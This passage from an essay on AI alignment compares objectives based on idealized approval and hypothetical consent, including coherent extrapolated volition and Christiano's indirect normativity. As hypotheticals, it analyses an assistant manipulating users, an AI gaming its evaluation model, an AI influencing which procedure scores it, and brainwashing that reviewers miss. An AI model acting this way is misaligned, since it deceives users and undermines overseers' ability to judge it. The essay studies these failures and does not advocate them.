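| At least as good as inaction from every outlook | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch | Leave him alone, if the poet would have preferred that |

None of them lets the trainer nudge Diana.

The veto also gives less protection when a system does several things at once. Over three steps, the original Bob scores inaction at 30, and one conspiracy video followed by inaction at -100 + 10 + 10 = -80. Suppose the recommender also does useful work worth 120 points to Bob under either outlook. If it does the work and shows one conspiracy video, the original Bob scores the package at 120 - 80 = 40, more than the 30 he gives inaction. The converted Bob gives inaction -300 and the package 20, so he doesn't object either. The rule also permits doing the work without the video. The original Bob would prefer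 that option and the converted Bob would prefer the package, so the rule doesn't determine which one the system picks.

How much the rule permits depends on what inaction means. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to define, and recommend extra caution when it is. For a new app, inaction may mean the user never installs it. If a system already runs a town's water supply and nobody else knows how, inaction may mean the town has no water, and the residents would prefer almost any policy to that. A designer could instead set the baseline to the town as it was before the system took over. The system would then have to leave residents at least as well off as they were when their own engineers ran the supply, as judged by every version of the residents that the designer chose to count.

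## Idealized approval and hypothetical consent

The patient who refuses a useful scan because he thinks it will poison him would probably accept it if he knew the facts. Counterfactual approval doesn't help him, because the system didn't cause his mistaken belief. *Idealized approval* is the approval people would give under improved conditions, such as full information and time to reflect, and is meant to correct their own mistakes as well. *Hypothetical consent* is the permission they would give under such conditions, even if nobody asks for it.

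In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the resulting objective is a utility function over possible worlds w:

$$U(w) = \text{a person's verdict on } w \text{ after idealized reflection}$$

Flattering today's user should not raise this score, since a better-informed user would see through the flattery. But the repair depends on five premises:

1. There is a definite answer to what a person would approve under the improved conditions.
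2. The conditions improve the person's judgment and don't merely change it.
3. The answer has authority over what the person says now.
4. The system can estimate the answer.
5. The system can't raise its score by influencing the answer or the estimate.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal comes from an AI researcher, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which it would work out by predicting how people's wishes would change under four conditions:

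| If people... | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | False beliefs | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B |
| Thought faster | Poor planning | Someone building an elaborate rig to reach a banana sees a simpler way |
| Were more as they wish to be | Desires they disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody |
| Had grown up further together | Views formed in isolation | Fred's opinions develop through contact with other people |

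The AI then has to combine the wishes of billions of people, and Yudkowsky didn't want a majority vote. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If strength is scored from 0 to 10, for example, ten people at 9 total 90 points, while sixty people at 1 total 60. To calculate these scores, a designer has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

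Yudkowsky named three things that make a prediction of a person's wishes less fit to act on. *Spread* means that the wishes could turn out in several ways. *Muddle* means that they conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not given one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

Yudkowsky wanted weak predictions about humanity's wishes to count for more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thought this might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes, but not encouraging people to fill their lives with them. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

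Two days after drafting the rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the AI's first version. That version's main task would be to find out what procedure people would want in its place, so the programmers would not need to get everything right. They would still have to choose a starting procedure, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting procedures, even if all were satisfactory, might lead to different results.

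### A precise definition and a few hours at a desk

Yudkowsky called the procedure itself "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify one exactly. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. In outline, Christiano's definition works like this:

1. Take detailed scans of a person's brain.
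2. Search the possible computer programs for a simple one that explains the scans, and use it as a model of the person.
3. Define an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has unlimited computing power and can think for as long as they like.
4. Let the person finish by naming a number.
5. Give the AI the objective of making that number as large as possible.

The AI's behaviour can affect the number because the imaginary person can simulate the AI and judge what it does. The AI only needs to reason about the result of the process, so nobody has to run all of it. The AI can learn about the result by watching real people.

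Christiano had argued that an AI able to reason as well as people would realize that torturing humans scores badly. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, a critic doubted this and imagined replacing the scans in the definition with a cryptographic fingerprint that the AI couldn't reverse. People would still expect torture to score badly, but the AI couldn't work that out from the definition alone.

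Other commenters worried that the imaginary person, shut in a box for life with a moral question, might answer out of spite, or might use unlimited computing power to create an attractive companion and never return to the question. Christiano replied that the person could build a pleasant environment and a community to work with, but he conceded that their values might still change. For example, they might start to care more about hypothetical people after realizing that they were hypothetical themselves. He considered the definition the first precise goal he knew of that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", but not an adequate solution to controlling AI.

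Christiano chose conditions much closer to ordinary life for Arthur, the approval-directed agent he described in 2014. In Arbital's copy of the essay, he suggests using the answer a person would give after a few hours at their own desk on an ordinary day. A short period is easier to predict and leaves the person less time to reach strange conclusions, such as that they are living in a simulation.

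A few hours would be enough for the patient to learn that the scan is safe, but probably would not have changed the mind of a slaveholder who had never questioned slavery. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look much further ahead because some of today's normal practices may seem as terrible to later generations as slavery does to us.

*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a way to get more reflection from a limited amount of a person's time. The person helps with about 1% of questions, and a program predicts their answers to the rest. Because the answer to a hard question can draw on answers to other questions, many short pieces of thinking can add up to a long one. A mistake in one answer can also spread to others.

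### Ideal observers, advisers and contracts

Philosophers had worked on similar ideas for decades. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or distorting passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

Ideal adviser theories are about what is good for a particular person. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He required that this exposure not rely on anyone's prestige, rewards or punishments, or artificially induced moods. These conditions would rule out many methods a flattering chatbot might use.

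Peter Railton's 1986 version is based on what a person, if fully informed, would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who craves milk but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty, so the theory uses his advice for the actual Lonnie rather than his own cravings. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing in 2012 about the danger of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, recommended theories of this general kind as a starting point for machine ethics.

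Hypothetical consent is best known from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or beliefs about the good life. T. M. Scanlon later argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

Rawls improves people's judgment by taking information away, while Firth and Railton add it. Both can be sensible. A juror should know the evidence but perhaps not the defendant's race, and a person choosing a drink should know everything about the drinks. A designer therefore has to decide which facts an idealized judge should have, and can't simply include as many as possible. Scanlon's test also requires a judgment about which objections are reasonable.

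### Whether hypothetical agreement binds anyone

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, a man doesn't know the value of his painting on Monday and would sell it for $100, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

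Hypothetical agreement doesn't bind people, even when it is well informed. The painting's owner was less informed on Monday, but if an expert owned another painting and would gladly have sold it at a good price, a buyer still wouldn't be entitled to take it without the expert's actual agreement. Actual consent gives people control over what happens to them, while hypothetical consent can show that a deal would be good for them and still leave someone else in control.

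If hypothetical consent is enough to pass a consent gate, the AI system no longer has to persuade residents before running their town's water supply. It can go ahead despite their objections, as long as it predicts that they would agree if they were well informed.

A defender can reply that hypothetical agreement is meant to draw attention to reasons that already apply, not to bind people as a signature does. Dworkin himself interpreted Rawls in roughly this way. Doctors who operate on an unconscious patient rely on something similar when they consider what the patient would have wanted. This answers the objection about contracts, but it means that the reasons, rather than the hypothetical agreement, provide the justification. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* makes the related point that someone who understands moral questions must be able to wonder whether doing what people would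 hypothetically consent to is really right.

A designer also has to decide what happens when a conscious person refuses. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life, a helpful person should do only what a friend would readily accept if someone explained it. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the refusal, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He thought that a superintelligent AI, which he compared to a genie, calls for different precautions. In his view, it would not be kind to give the friend a genie that explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it anyway.

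### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person may have no single informed viewpoint. To compare possible lives, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences exclude others. For example, part of living in a traditional Amish community may be knowing little about the alternatives, so someone who has already sampled many other lives can't experience it as its members do.

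An adviser who lived through the options one after another would also judge each one in light of the earlier ones. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives and restoring it all at the end might prevent this, but the adviser's judgment would then depend on how they react to suddenly remembering dozens of lives, which seems a poor guide to what is good for anyone.

In 1995, Connie Rosati added the objection that learning to appreciate different lives may turn an adviser into someone whose concerns mean little to the person seeking advice. For example, appreciating a monk's life may require a taste for silence, and appreciating a comedian's may require a taste for attention. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a similar worry by contrasting a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract question about a simulated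 grid.

The objections are much weaker against modest improvements. Fred needs to learn one fact about a box, and the patient needs a few facts about a scan, but neither has to experience another life. For harder questions, a designer could act only where a person would reach the same verdict under every reasonable way of informing them. This rule would handle the scan, but for choices between ways of life, the verdict would often depend on how the person was informed, and the rule would give no answer. The designer would also have to decide which ways of informing someone are reasonable.

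### Why improve the judge?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory should appeal to idealized approval rather than actual approval. People prefer an accurate clock to a broken one because it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the clock. If what is good is likewise independent of anyone's approval, a careful judge is preferable to a careless one because the careful judge is more likely to detect it. But some theories of idealized approval hold that approval is what makes things good. On those theories, there is no prior goodness for a careful judge to detect, so requiring improved conditions seems arbitrary.

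One reply is that misinformed people are approving of something other than the option they actually face. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, wants gin, so correcting him serves a desire he already has. This reply works well for the diamond, petrol and scan examples. It doesn't explain why the judge should also be calmer, kinder or more patient, since those changes go beyond correcting mistakes about the option.

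Even true information can make judgment worse. Allan Gibbard's example is someone who becomes so vividly aware of what goes on in other people's digestive systems that they can no longer bear to eat in company. Few people would say this person has discovered that eating in company is bad. To exclude cases like this, a designer has to decide that some reactions to the truth are distortions.

Yudkowsky's answer is that the AI should predict people's wishes in the way they would want it to, leaving out the desires they would want it to ignore. He expected this to exclude some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But the wishes about the procedure must come from either actual or idealized people. Actual people may endorse a bad procedure out of prejudice, and idealized people may endorse the procedure they went through because of how it changed them. For example,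 people might come to trust solitary meditation after a year of it, or debate after a year of debating.

A designer can avoid Enoch's objection by treating idealized approval only as evidence of what is good, just as a clock's reading is evidence of the time. This gives the designer a clear reason to want a well-informed judge. But the designer then has to say what the approval is evidence of, which the appeal to approval was supposed to make unnecessary.

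### Two verdicts on one dinner

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the assistant's designer wants it to do whatever a better-informed Alice would approve, and that eating this way would raise her ten-year risk of a heart attack from 10% to 14%.

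Under one procedure, Alice reads these figures and thinks for three hours at a desk with no food in sight. She decides that four extra heart attacks per 100 people like her are too many, so the assistant refuses the order.

Under another version, she lives through ten simulated years on the strict diet and ten on the relaxed one, and then compares them. On the strict diet, she misses a weekly meal with friends. On the relaxed diet, she has an 86% chance of avoiding a heart attack. If she avoids one, she concludes that she worried too much, and the assistant places the order.

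Both procedures give Alice accurate information without flattering or pressuring her. At the desk she sees the risk clearly but gets little sense of how dreary the diet will become, whereas in the simulation she feels what the diet is like but usually doesn't see the risk.

Running the simulation more often doesn't obviously help. After 20 runs of the relaxed life, she has a 95% chance of having lived through at least one heart attack, and she might then fear another far more than a difference of four percentage points warrants. The order may matter too, because the relaxed diet will probably seem more enjoyable after ten years of the strict one.

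Asking what Alice would want if she were more like the person she wishes to be doesn't resolve the disagreement. She may wish that she didn't crave fast food, which favours refusing the order, and also wish that she were less anxious about her health, which favours placing it.

The designer can reasonably choose the desk because it protects Alice's health, or the simulation because it gives weight to the quality of her daily life. But both reasons are opinions about how Alice should live, and neither procedure provides a neutral way to choose between them.

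### Where the incentive goes

If the designer fixes the procedure in advance and the assistant can predict its result correctly, the assistant no longer gains by soothing Alice's worries. This is an improvement over rating forms. In Carroll and colleagues' story, an assistant trained for Alice's future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries because that works better than continually urging her to eat well.

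But the assistant may be able to influence the choice of procedure. Suppose it earns one point for each weekly order that the idealized Alice approves and nothing for a refusal. Over a year, it would earn 52 points with the simulation and none with the desk. If it also advises the company on how to design such procedures, it has an incentive to argue for simulations. Its arguments might be good, which would make the incentive hard to notice.

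Estimating idealized approval creates another opportunity for manipulation. Nobody can observe the idealized Alice, so a developer might send 200 real users through the desk procedure and train a model to predict their verdicts. If the assistant has spent a year reassuring those users, three hours of thought at the desk may not undo its influence. Training the assistant to get favorable predictions from this model would also reward it for exploiting the model's errors.

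An AI may be able to influence even an imaginary judge. In the discussion of Christiano's 2012 definition, one commenter feared that the AI could get the hypothetical person to choose a goal that was easy to maximize. The AI couldn't send this person messages, but if the person predicts how the AI would respond to each possible goal, the AI's dispositions affect which goal the person picks. The AI could then in effect bargain or threaten. Another commenter answered that the person should produce a goal without considering the AI at all. That prevents this kind of influence, but it also stops the person from checking how the AI would interpret the goal.

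Reflection can go wrong without an AI interfering, because people can find bad arguments convincing. Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human values may resemble a machine learning system that works well only in situations like those it was trained on. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what people would most like may end up searching for cases in which their judgment fails. Dai also thought that AI would learn manipulation more easily than defence against it, because a manipulator can easily check whether its target has adopted the intended view, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

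More time to reflect may therefore make the verdict worse. Suppose each new argument has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading a person of an attractive but false view, and nobody who adopts the view ever gives it up. The chance that the person holds the view is about 1% after ten arguments and more than 99% after 5,000.

If later arguments can correct the mistake, the danger is much smaller. When each further argument gives a misled person a one in 100 chance of recovering, the share of misled people settles at

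$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

however long they reflect. Long reflection is fairly safe if false views are easier to leave than to enter. It is dangerous if some views teach people to distrust whoever disagrees, as a cult does.

Christiano later proposed relying on what real people conclude after an AI has kept them safe and given them time. To discourage the AI from corrupting them, he suggested asking people at regular intervals how much of what they valued they had lost by becoming who they now were. The AI's score would be their final verdict multiplied by the share of value that survived each interval:

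$$U = V \times (1-\ell_1)(1-\ell_2)\cdots(1-\ell_n)$$

V is the final verdict, from 0 to 1, and each ℓ is the loss over one interval.

With 100 intervals, a loss of 0.1% in each, and a final verdict of 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.72. If the AI brainwashes people into giving a perfect verdict, but one review records a loss of 95%, its score falls to about 0.05. Because the factors are multiplied, later praise can't make up for the damage. But if the reviewers miss the brainwashing and record the usual 0.1%, the AI scores 0.90, more than it would have earned honestly. Christiano accepted that the reviewers would have to understand whatever the AI understood about its effects on people. They would have to solve the informed oversight problem and decide which changes in a person are losses.

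Another option is to let AI systems do the reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change in response to moral arguments, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such a system would have less need to persuade people. But a bad argument that persuaded the system could affect every decision it made afterward. Its testers would also have to judge in advance which changes in its values were improvements.

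Carroll and colleagues include coherent extrapolated volition among what they call *privileged reward* objectives, which score every step by one chosen outlook θ*:

$$U_{PR} = R_{\theta^*}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta^*}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

They see nothing wrong with this if θ* leads to good behaviour, but point out that choosing θ* is a normative decision and hard to do well in complex settings. Choosing θ* also doesn't remove every incentive to change people. If the idealized Derek still thinks poetry is worth the misery, his assistant will make him a poet, and his later complaints won't affect the score unless the designer gives them weight in θ* or lets him overrule it.
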